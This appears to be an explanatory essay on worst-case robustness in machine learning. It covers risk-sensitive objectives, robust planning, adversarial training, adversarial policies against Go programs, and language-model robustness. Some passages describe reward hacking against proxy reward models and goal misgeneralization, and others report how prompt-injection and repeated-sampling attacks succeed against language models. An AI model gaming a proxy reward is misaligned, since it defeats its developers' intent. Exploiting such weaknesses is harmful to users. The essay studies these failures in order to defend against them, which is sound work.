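where $Z$ is the total reward, $v$ is the reward at the $\alpha$ quantile, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{Z \le v\}$ is 1 for outcomes in the worst share and 0 for all others. The algorithm estimates $v$ from a batch of attempts and makes the actions in the worst attempts less likely.

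Suppose the database policy skips the check on a share $q$ of jobs, and 1% of backups are corrupt. Its average reward is $0.4 + 0.09q$, so ordinary training raises $q$. Its CVaR over the worst 5% of jobs is $0.4 - 10.08q$ for $q$ below about 96%, so CVaR training pushes $q$ down more than 100 times as strongly as ordinary training pushes it up. The resulting policy always checks, and its average reward per job is 0.09 below the best possible average.

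The bigger problem is the amount of data required. No backup is corrupt in 37% of batches of 100 jobs. A policy that always skips the check then gets a reward of 1 on every job, including the worst five, so those batches provide no training signal. Pass/fail rewards can also leave the objective flat. CVaR at $\alpha$ = 5% stays at zero until the policy fails less than 5% of the time, so reducing failures from 10% to 9% doesn't raise it. A developer can avoid this by starting with $\alpha$ at 100%, which is ordinary training, and lowering it gradually.

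### When the environment's rules are uncertain

A robot that learns in a simulator may face different physics in the real world. The standard model for such problems is a Markov decision process, which specifies the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process gives a set of possible probabilities instead, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of them.

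This is computationally intractable for general sets. Researchers therefore usually assume rectangularity, which means that an opponent can choose the probabilities for each state, or for each state and action, independently of the others. Robust value iteration then finds the best policy by repeating

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

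until the values stop changing. Here $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, and $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of possible probabilities for the next state after action $a$. Ordinary value iteration is the same without the minimum.

Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent can learn such a policy using only samples from the ordinary simulator. One of their sets is the contamination set, in which the simulator is right with probability $1-\delta$ and anything at all may happen with probability $\delta$. The agent can estimate the worst-case value of the next state as

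$$(1-\delta)\,V(s') + \delta \min_x V(x),$$

where $s'$ is the state the simulator produced and the minimum covers all states $x$.

The choice of set strongly affects the robust policy. The last term is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect which action is best. If $\delta$ is the same everywhere, the robust policy is the ordinary optimal policy for an agent that discounts the future more heavily. On a grid with a cliff, this gives the agent no extra reason to stay away from the edge, because it assumes it could fall from any square. A Wasserstein set, which Xu and colleagues also cover, limits how far the opponent can move probability between states. If distance on the grid defines "far", the agent mainly risks falling when it is near the edge, so a detour becomes worthwhile.

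Rectangularity can also make policies too cautious. Suppose a delivery robot's route has two stretches and exactly one of them is icy, though nobody knows which. The robot falls 20% of the time when it crosses an icy stretch, so it completes the route 80% of the time. A rectangular set lets the opponent make both stretches icy, which lowers the worst case to 64%. The robust policy would take a detour that succeeds only 70% of the time, although the direct route is better whichever stretch is icy.

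In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) make the related complaint that the wind a drone faces isn't adversarial, so planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative. Their main concern is ties between actions that are equally good in the worst case. Suppose one action leads to a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and another with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0 and both actions are worthless. A maximin rule therefore ranks them equally, even though the second action is better for every other value of $\xi$.

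They respond by also requiring the policy to be best-effort, meaning that no other policy dominates it. A policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every possible set of probabilities and better under at least one. Abate and colleagues prove that some policy always satisfies both requirements. It can often be found easily by taking all the policies with the best worst case and keeping those that do best under the most favourable probabilities. If only one policy remains, it is best-effort. If several remain, further tests of how fast their values change will separate them.

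They tested this on grids where a robot could slip. Each move came in two versions, one with a fixed chance of slipping and one whose chance could be lower but never higher. PRISM, a widely used program for such problems, tended to return whichever version came first in its input. It returned the better version in about 22% of states when that version came second and in 85% to 90% when it came first. With the tie-breaker, the figure was always 100%, and the computation took less than twice as long.

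This is a good answer to the problem of ties, because the improvement doesn't worsen the worst case. It doesn't solve over-caution, because the method still rules out any policy whose worst case is slightly below the best achievable worst case, however much better that policy is elsewhere. Abate and colleagues leave such near-ties to future work.

### Choosing training environments by regret

When developers use a worst case to choose training environments, they usually measure it by regret, because a maximin adversary could just pick unsolvable levels. Regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score. Methods that do this are called *unsupervised environment design*. The uncertainty set contains the levels that a generator can produce. An adversary looks for the levels with the highest regret, the agent trains on them, and the process repeats. The best achievable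 score is generally unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies this to agents that learn the wrong goal, like the CoinRun agent that ran right instead of going for the coin. The outcome depends on how often training includes distinguishing levels, where the intended goal and the easier proxy lead to different behaviour. In a game called Cheese in the Corner, an agent that always heads for the corner might fail on only 1% of levels, so ordinary training has little to correct. But an adversary that maximises regret would concentrate on those levels.

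The experiments mostly confirmed this. The adversaries chose distinguishing levels more often than those levels occurred in the original distribution, except in the game Keys and Chests with one of the ways of estimating regret. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some methods worked with even fewer. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels still learned the wrong goal at proportions like these.

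When going for the real goal also works well on ordinary levels, as in the cheese game, the main drawback is that the agent gets less practice on common levels. The method works only if the generator can produce distinguishing levels. If the cheese is always in the corner, regret is zero everywhere and the adversary has no such level to find. The method also needs a good search, since a policy can look robust just because the search was weak. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the settings that made the strongest attackers against one policy often failed against another.

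### When the reward is wrong

Worst-case training can also guard against errors in the reward itself. Developers usually train on a proxy, such as a reward model, because they can't measure what they want. Reward hacking occurs when a policy that optimises the proxy does worse on the true reward than a reference policy. The KL penalty already protects against some changes to the reward. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead use an uncertainty set of all rewards that have a given correlation $\rho$ with the proxy on the states and actions that the reference policy visits.

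We can work out the worst reward in this set directly. We rescale the proxy and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy.

1. The true reward is then $\rho$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an unknown part that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy.
2. Let $g$ be the new policy's average proxy reward. The first part of the true reward contributes $\rho g$.
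3. The new policy takes some actions more often than the reference policy and others less often. Let $\chi^2$ be the variance of the ratio between the two frequencies. The proxy accounts for $g^2$ of this variance, and the rest is a change in behaviour that the proxy doesn't explain.
4. The adversary makes the unknown part bad exactly where the new policy has made such unexplained changes. The guaranteed improvement is therefore

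$$\rho g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

Training maximises this quantity. If $\rho$ is 0.4 and the policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation, the guarantee is positive only when $\chi^2$ is below about 1.19. If $\rho$ is 0.9 instead, the policy can change far more, up to a $\chi^2$ of about 5.3. With a weak proxy, the guarantee is therefore positive only for changes that closely follow the proxy.

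Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring and tomato watering. They also used it to train a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The main baseline was ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation), which penalises $\chi^2$ without subtracting $g^2$. The max-min policies had better worst-case rewards and stayed competitive on the true reward. In the language-model test, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly.

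That result partly reflects how they measured it. They chose the $\rho$ that gave the best worst-case result in each environment, then scored the policies with the same $\rho$. A fairer test is to score the policies when the true correlation differs from $\rho$. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards at each of several correlations for the traffic and pandemic tasks. The max-min policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, so its advantage doesn't depend on guessing $\rho$ exactly.

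But the guarantee holds only if the new policy stays within situations that the reference policy visited. Elsewhere, the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues excluded trajectories that entered such situations from their worst-case reward calculations, and reported separately how often those trajectories occurred. They also warn that the network that detects unfamiliar behaviour may miss rare events. This is a serious weakness for handling tail risk, because many of the worst failures would happen in unfamiliar situations.

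They acknowledge that the full set can make a policy over-cautious, so they also tried a smaller set containing only rewards that combine known features, such as speed and commuting time, with unknown weights. The smaller set gave the best worst-case results when the list of features was right, but its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on other features.

Quantilisers are a simpler defence against a mistaken reward. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions $\pi_0$ that people trust, such as what careful employees would do. It ranks the actions by estimated reward and picks at random from the top share $q$, in proportion to $\pi_0$. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was, so for any cost $c(a) \ge 0$,

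$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

If trusted employees would lose a database on one job in 100,000, a quantiliser with $q$ = 1% will do so on at most one in 1,000, however wrong its reward function is about data loss. The uncertainty set contains every cost function whose average under the trusted distribution is low. A quantiliser multiplies the probability of good-looking actions by up to $1/q$, much as the opponent in CVaR may multiply the probability of any bad outcome by $1/\alpha$.

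However, a quantiliser can't reliably choose the best action if trusted people rarely take it. The bound also gives no way to choose $q$. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* compares $q$ to a knob that gives better and better results as the user turns it up, with no indication of when to stop. It adds that a quantiliser might build an unrestricted maximiser if highly capable AI systems are common, because doing so would no longer be unusual.

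A commenter on the essay was more worried about long sequences of decisions. If a system quantilises each of 100 steps separately with $q$ = 50%, a harmful sequence can become up to $2^{100}$ times as likely. Quantilising over whole plans limits the increase to a factor of 2, but the system then needs a trusted distribution over whole plans and has to find the top half of them.

### When the truth lies outside every model

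The upper bound on a Bayesian predictor's regret is infinite if its prior gives the true environment zero probability. An AI system in the real world is likely to be in this position, because it can't exactly model all the people and other systems that are at least as complex as itself. A Bayesian agent may then grow confident in a wrong model.

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making intended to deal with this. Its hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, so a hypothesis can specify what the agent knows and leave the rest open. For example, it might specify only that the probability of a payout is between 30% and 70%. The agent then chooses by Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin rule, with an addition for learning from evidence.

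The addition is necessary because only updating each distribution can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. One bet pays \$100 for red or yellow, and its expected value could be as low as \$33. Another pays \$100 for black or yellow, and its expected value is \$67 whatever the proportion, so a maximin agent prefers it. Now the agent draws a ball and learns that it isn't yellow. There might be no black balls, whereas the chance of red is at least one third, so the agent would switch to the first bet, even though its original plan of keeping the second had the better guarantee.

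An infra-Bayesian agent avoids the switch by remembering what each distribution expected from the outcomes that didn't happen. It evaluates a policy's reward $f$ as

$$\min_{(\lambda\mu,\, b)} \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f] + b,$$

where $\mu$ is a distribution, $\lambda$ is a scale and the offset $b$ carries over the value of the branches that the evidence has ruled out. With the urn, $b$ is high when there are many yellow balls, which is exactly when there are few black ones. The second bet is therefore still worth \$67 in total for every distribution, and the agent keeps it.

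Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026) built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. They checked that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when its set contains a single distribution, then tested it on three small problems.

In one problem, an agent chooses between two slot machines whose payout probabilities may change every round, even adversarially. The first pays 1 with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round. Its regret is at most 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always plays the first. But the Bayesian baselines were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and Aryal and colleagues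 acknowledge that a uniform prior would also choose the second machine. An agent that plays the first machine on a random 37.5% of rounds would limit regret better than the maximin choice does, to at most 0.19 per round.

Another test is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do. The agent can take only that box, or also take a second one that always contains \$1. The first box contains \$10 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the second, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the first box has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched to doing so at that point. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the problem tests its decision rule rather than its ability to learn.

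The last problem is the most informative about tail risk. Two slot machines pay 1 with probabilities of 30% and 70%, and the agent has to find out which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also has a small chance of a 1,000 loss. The infra-Bayesian agent did not estimate how likely it was to be in a risky world and prepared for the worse case. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the action with the highest expected reward.

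| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, though, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. The better machine earns 0.4 more per play, so with a regret of 39.6, the agent used the worse machine 99 times. The other regrets imply that each run had 100 plays.

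By the same figures, avoiding the better machine loses 0.4 per play in a safe world and gains 9.6 in a risky one, so a Bayesian agent would also avoid it if it put the chance of a risky world above 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that nobody has to choose that probability. Its designers do have to decide whether to include risky worlds at all, and if the true chance of a risky world is one in a million, including them loses almost 0.4 per play on average.

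Aryal and colleagues note that their agent handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, and that its regret still grows in proportion to time. The experiments also don't fully match the theory's motive, because the designers put the risky worlds in the agent's set and so didn't test a hazard that nobody listed. A set can cover worlds too complex for the agent to describe if they obey the set's stated limits, but it doesn't protect against a world that breaks those limits.

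## What happens when an opponent searches for failures?

Training and testing usually weight a failure by how often it happens. This gives little protection once someone who could profit from a failure starts looking for one. Suppose a system fails on a share $p$ = 1/10,000 of inputs. Ordinary users will rarely notice, but someone who tries $k$ random inputs finds at least one failure with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, which is 63% for 10,000 tries and 99% for 50,000. They can then reuse the input that caused the failure as often as they like.

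In the database example, the fast policy is better when 1% of backups are corrupt. If a rival could damage the backup before each job, the same policy would lose 50 every time.

Opponents can also do much better than random search. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that read 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly. Its accuracy dropped to 6.4% when they used its gradient to choose a limited change in the brightness of each pixel. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

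### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training includes the opponent in the training objective. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label and $S$ is the set of changes the opponent may make. The objective takes the worst case over changes to each image but still averages over images.

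Training alternates between two loops:

1. The inner loop plays the opponent. It starts from a random allowed change and takes several small steps that raise the loss, returning to $S$ whenever a step leaves it.
2. The outer loop trains the network. It adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images.

The outer step is valid in theory if the loss is smooth and the inner loop finds the worst change. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but the loss on changed images still fell steadily in the experiments. Mądry and colleagues also restarted the inner loop 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at many different changes with very similar losses, which suggests that much worse changes are hard to find with gradients, though some may exist.

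On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the opponent could change each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unchanged photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% for an ordinarily trained one. Its accuracy under attack was 50.0% when the opponent took seven steps to search for an error and 45.8% when it took 20, so the measured robustness depends on how hard the opponent searches.

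Robustness also required larger networks. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task assigned every image to the same class when trained against a strong opponent. The protection extended little beyond the changes in $S$. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell sharply when the changes slightly exceeded the limit used in training.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which robustness must reduce ordinary accuracy. Each input has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each a random number with mean $0.04y$ and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all of them nearly always has the same sign as the label.

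An opponent who can shift every feature by up to 0.08 can't disguise the strong feature, but can move the mean of the weak ones to $-0.04y$. The average of the weak features then nearly always points to the wrong label.

In ordinary use, the strong feature and the weak average disagree on about 5% of inputs, and the weak average is right on those inputs. Under attack, they disagree on about 95% of inputs, and the strong feature is right. If the classifier follows the strong feature in a share $a$ of disagreements, its accuracy is about $1 - 0.05a$ in ordinary use and about $0.95a$ under attack.

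| Share of disagreements in which it trusts the strong feature | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier in this setting can gain more than 19 points of accuracy under attack for each point of ordinary accuracy it gives up. Extra data doesn't help, because the most accurate classifier on ordinary inputs relies on the weak features. They also prove that a standard linear classifier trained on average loss is over 99% accurate on ordinary inputs but under 1% accurate under attack, whereas adversarial training makes it 95% accurate in both cases.

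*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes a similar conflict when conditions change without an opponent, and recommends relying on features that cause the outcome. That advice is less useful against an opponent who can also alter the causes.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. One is the ordinary error. The other is the boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that an allowed change can push them across. Their training method, TRADES, minimises

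$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + w \max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big],$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $x'$ is a changed version of $x$. The second term penalises the network for changing its answer, and the weight $w$ sets how much that matters compared with ordinary accuracy. They varied this weight on CIFAR-10:

| Weight $w$ | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
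| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

If all errors are equally bad, the network with $w$ = 0.1 has the best average accuracy when opponents attack fewer than about 19% of inputs, the one with $w$ = 1 is best from there to about 47%, and the one with $w$ = 5 is best above that. A developer who tests mostly on ordinary inputs will therefore select the most fragile of the three. On handwritten digits, however, raising $w$ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

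### Is the price avoidable?

In Tsipras and colleagues' example, no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image collections don't force this trade-off. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Typical attacks change each pixel by at most 0.031, so they can't turn an image from one class into one from another. A classifier that picks the nearest class would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on such images.

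This shows only that a good classifier exists, since building it this way requires knowing where every possible image of each class lies. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained with existing robust methods did much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap and improved accuracy with and without attacks.

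Classifiers fail against an opponent partly because robustness can require more training data than ordinary accuracy does. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two bell-shaped clusters of points in $d$ dimensions, with an overlap small enough that one example suffices to learn a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy. If an opponent may move each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, learning an accurate classifier takes on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, and no learning algorithm can succeed with many fewer.

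This happens because a classifier learned from one example has a small error in every coordinate. On ordinary inputs these errors mostly cancel out, but an opponent can choose the direction to push each coordinate so that the errors add up. Only averaging over more examples shrinks the errors. The proof needs only one fixed change per class, so the result also covers a fixed bad shift, without an opponent who adapts to the classifier.

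Experiments showed the same pattern. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that resisted attacks on all its CIFAR-10 training images but classified only 47% of new images correctly under attack. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

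Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy even when a perfect classifier exists. Suppose the correct weights on two inputs are 1 and 0, and the training data contain no information about either. An algorithm that prefers small weights sets both to 0. Now we add a correct example in which both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5, so the first weight has improved but the second is now wrong. If the second input typically varies much more than the first, adding the correct example makes ordinary predictions worse.

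Their remedy is robust self-training. A network trained in the ordinary way labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a new network then trains against an opponent on these and the original images. They prove that this removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, it gave higher accuracy than plain adversarial training, both with and without attacks, for every size of training set they tried.

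They also found that adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy less as the amount of labelled data grows. Tsipras and colleagues saw a different trend when they started with very few images. Adversarial training at first improved ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, but began to reduce it as they added more images. Neither set of experiments shows what happens with vastly more data. For images, the loss of accuracy seems to come largely from limited data and imperfect methods. It's unavoidable only when an opponent can manipulate the best clues for ordinary inputs.

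### Policies that act over many steps

An opponent who interferes with a policy repeatedly can do more damage, because each bad action can lead to a worse situation. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, derive upper bounds on the loss when an opponent slightly alters what the policy observes at each step. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's ordinary discounted reward and $J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})$ its reward under the worst such interference. Their simplest bound is

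$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}) \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\mathrm{wc}})[s]\big],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward for one step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how much the interference changes the action probabilities in state $s$. The average covers the states that the policy visits in ordinary use. A policy whose actions hardly change when its observations are slightly wrong therefore has a worst case close to its average.

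The bound is loose, though. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the total reward is at most 100 and the multiplier is 20,000. If the opponent can shift the action probabilities by 0.1% on average, the policy loses at most 20. At 0.5%, the maximum loss rises to 100, so the bound doesn't rule out losing all the reward.

Andam and colleagues use the bounds mainly to guide training. Their algorithm maximises ordinary reward while trying to keep the estimated loss under attack below a chosen fraction of that reward. It raises the penalty for fragility when the loss exceeds this limit and lowers it otherwise. To make this practical, they estimate the constants from sampled data and leave out some terms, so the full guarantee doesn't apply to the trained policies.

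The comparison covers eight robust training methods on three simulated robots. The table shows the policy a developer would choose by ordinary reward and the one they would choose by reward under the worst attack. Each cell gives the ordinary reward, then the reward under that attack.

| Robot | Best ordinary reward | Best reward under attack |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,903, 3,728 | 4,983, 4,802 |
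| Hopper | 3,555, 1,129 | 2,617, 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 6,403, 185 | 5,585, 4,644 |

In every case, the policy with the highest ordinary reward is not the best one under attack. For Walker2d, that policy loses 97% of its reward under attack, while the more robust one earns only 13% less in ordinary use. Stricter robustness requirements did not always make policies more robust. When Andam and colleagues cut the tolerated loss from 20% to 10%, one method's reward under attack on HalfCheetah fell from 4,680 to 888.

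These figures come from tests with 2,328 trained attackers per method and robot. According to Andam and colleagues, earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200, few enough that a policy may look more robust than it is. Image classifiers have had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues list five earlier defences for CIFAR-10 whose accuracy fell to between 0% and 15% once other researchers attacked them properly.

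### Self-play and the Go results

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, should be the easiest place to train a worst-case-robust policy. Every finite game of this kind has a minimax strategy, which guarantees the best possible worst-case result. If a coin flip decides who moves first, a minimax player wins at least half its games on average against any opponent, counting a draw as half a win.

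In self-play, a program improves by playing against copies of itself. If it reaches a strategy that is a best reply to itself, that strategy is minimax, but it may never reach one. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that keeps learning the best reply to its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and every version loses to the next. Some algorithms avoid this cycle by training against a mixture of past versions.

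A further problem in Go is that no program can visit more than a tiny fraction of the possible positions. Self-play trains the program on the positions its own copies reach. Self-play is therefore average-case training on a distribution the program itself produces, and positions its copies avoid get almost no weight.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters using KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human. They stopped KataGo from learning further, then trained an adversary only on games against it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

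The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though a minimax player would have lost no more than about half. Human amateurs could beat the adversary, but it won against KataGo by steering the game towards a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won about 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs, and a human expert learned to beat them with it unaided, so the weakness wasn't specific to one network.

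Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* One version of KataGo was trained on hand-made examples of the positions it misjudged, another went through repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and the third used a different network architecture, a vision transformer. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries won 91% of games against the first version, 81% against the second and 78% against the third.

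Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one. Training had apparently corrected the network's errors on the examples it included, but not the general misjudgement behind them. Adversarial training has the same limit whenever the inner search takes a lot of compute, because the network learns only from the failures that the search finds. Go is also a favourable case for robustness because the rules are fixed, the opponent can make only legal moves, and a robust strategy certainly exists.

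### Language models

An attacker can send a language model almost any text, so the possible attacks are harder to specify than changes to pixels or moves in Go. Developers have hoped that larger models, adversarial training or longer reasoning would make models robust despite this.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models of many sizes on several classification tasks. Without explicit safety training, larger models weren't consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given robustness, but more computation overall, because they use more on each example.

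Howe and colleagues found that the success rate of attacks rose smoothly with the computation spent on them, even against adversarially trained models. In every model they studied, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did from more adversarial training. The researchers think this could reverse for much larger models, but that prediction extrapolates well beyond their measurements.

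Longer reasoning looks more promising. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini with more computation for each answer and no adversarial training for the tasks. For many attacks, the success rate fell towards zero as reasoning grew longer. It did not always fall this far, particularly when the rules left the right answer open to argument, since longer reasoning can't settle what the developers left vague.

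Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports tests in which attackers tried to make the model follow instructions planted in material it was reading. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded in 33.6% of cases when attackers had ten tries, and in 63.0% when they had 100.

If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten tries and 99% in 100. The observed figure for 100 tries is lower, which suggests that the model resists almost everything in some situations and is much weaker in others. Newer models may have lower rates, but a rate for single attempts will still understate the danger from an opponent who can keep trying and reuse whatever works.

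## Why do rare, severe failures survive training and testing?

Attackers find rare failures by searching for them. Ordinary use also reveals them, because a deployed system handles far more inputs than its developers can train or test it on.

Suppose a system fails at random on a share $p$ of inputs. The chance that $n$ independent training episodes contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$.

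| Failure rate | Chance of no failure in 100,000 episodes | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 100 |

A clean test run doesn't rule such failures out. By the rule of three, $n$ independent tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of passing all $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $-\ln(0.05)/n \approx 3.0/n$.

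After 100,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000, which still allows about 30,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one failure per billion uses would take 3 billion tests without a failure. The rule assumes the tests are independent draws from the situations that arise in deployment. If a developer produces 100,000 tests by rewording 1,000 scenarios, the real limit may be closer to 3 in 1,000.

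### No sample, no gradient

A failure that never appears in the sampled episodes contributes nothing to the gradient, however severe it is.

Suppose the database system can use a shortcut that earns a reward of 1 on almost every job, but on one job in a million destroys every customer's data, for a reward of −10 million. The shortcut's true average reward is about −9, so a policy that maximises expected reward should prefer the steady option, which earns 0.4. But in about 90% of training runs with 100,000 shortcut jobs, the shortcut never goes wrong and its sample average is exactly 1. In most of the other runs it goes wrong once, giving a sample average of about −99. These estimates are right on average across many runs, but a developer usually has only one run, and there is about a 90% chance that it will make the shortcut look better.

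The reward function in this example is correct, and the policy has a bad tail only because the evidence is missing. A risk-neutral objective can also favour a policy with a bad tail even when the evidence is complete. If the loss were 100,000 instead of 10 million, the shortcut's true average would be 0.9, and training would favour it even with unlimited data. To avoid that result, a developer has to change the objective, for example to CVaR over the worst 5% of jobs, under which the shortcut scores about −1. Changing the objective would not fix the original example, because the evidence would still be missing.

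*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) concludes that if a behaviour must not happen even once in deployment, developers can't rely on training to make it rare enough. They need some way to estimate its probability even when it hasn't appeared in their samples.

### Making rare outputs common

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same prompt safely most of the time and still occasionally fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass their safety training. For each request, it compared one answer, made by picking the most likely word at each step, with 10,000 random answers. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one answer an automated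 judge rated harmful.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase could come from mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe answers, 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful answer even from a perfectly safe model. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, though its error rate may differ between models.

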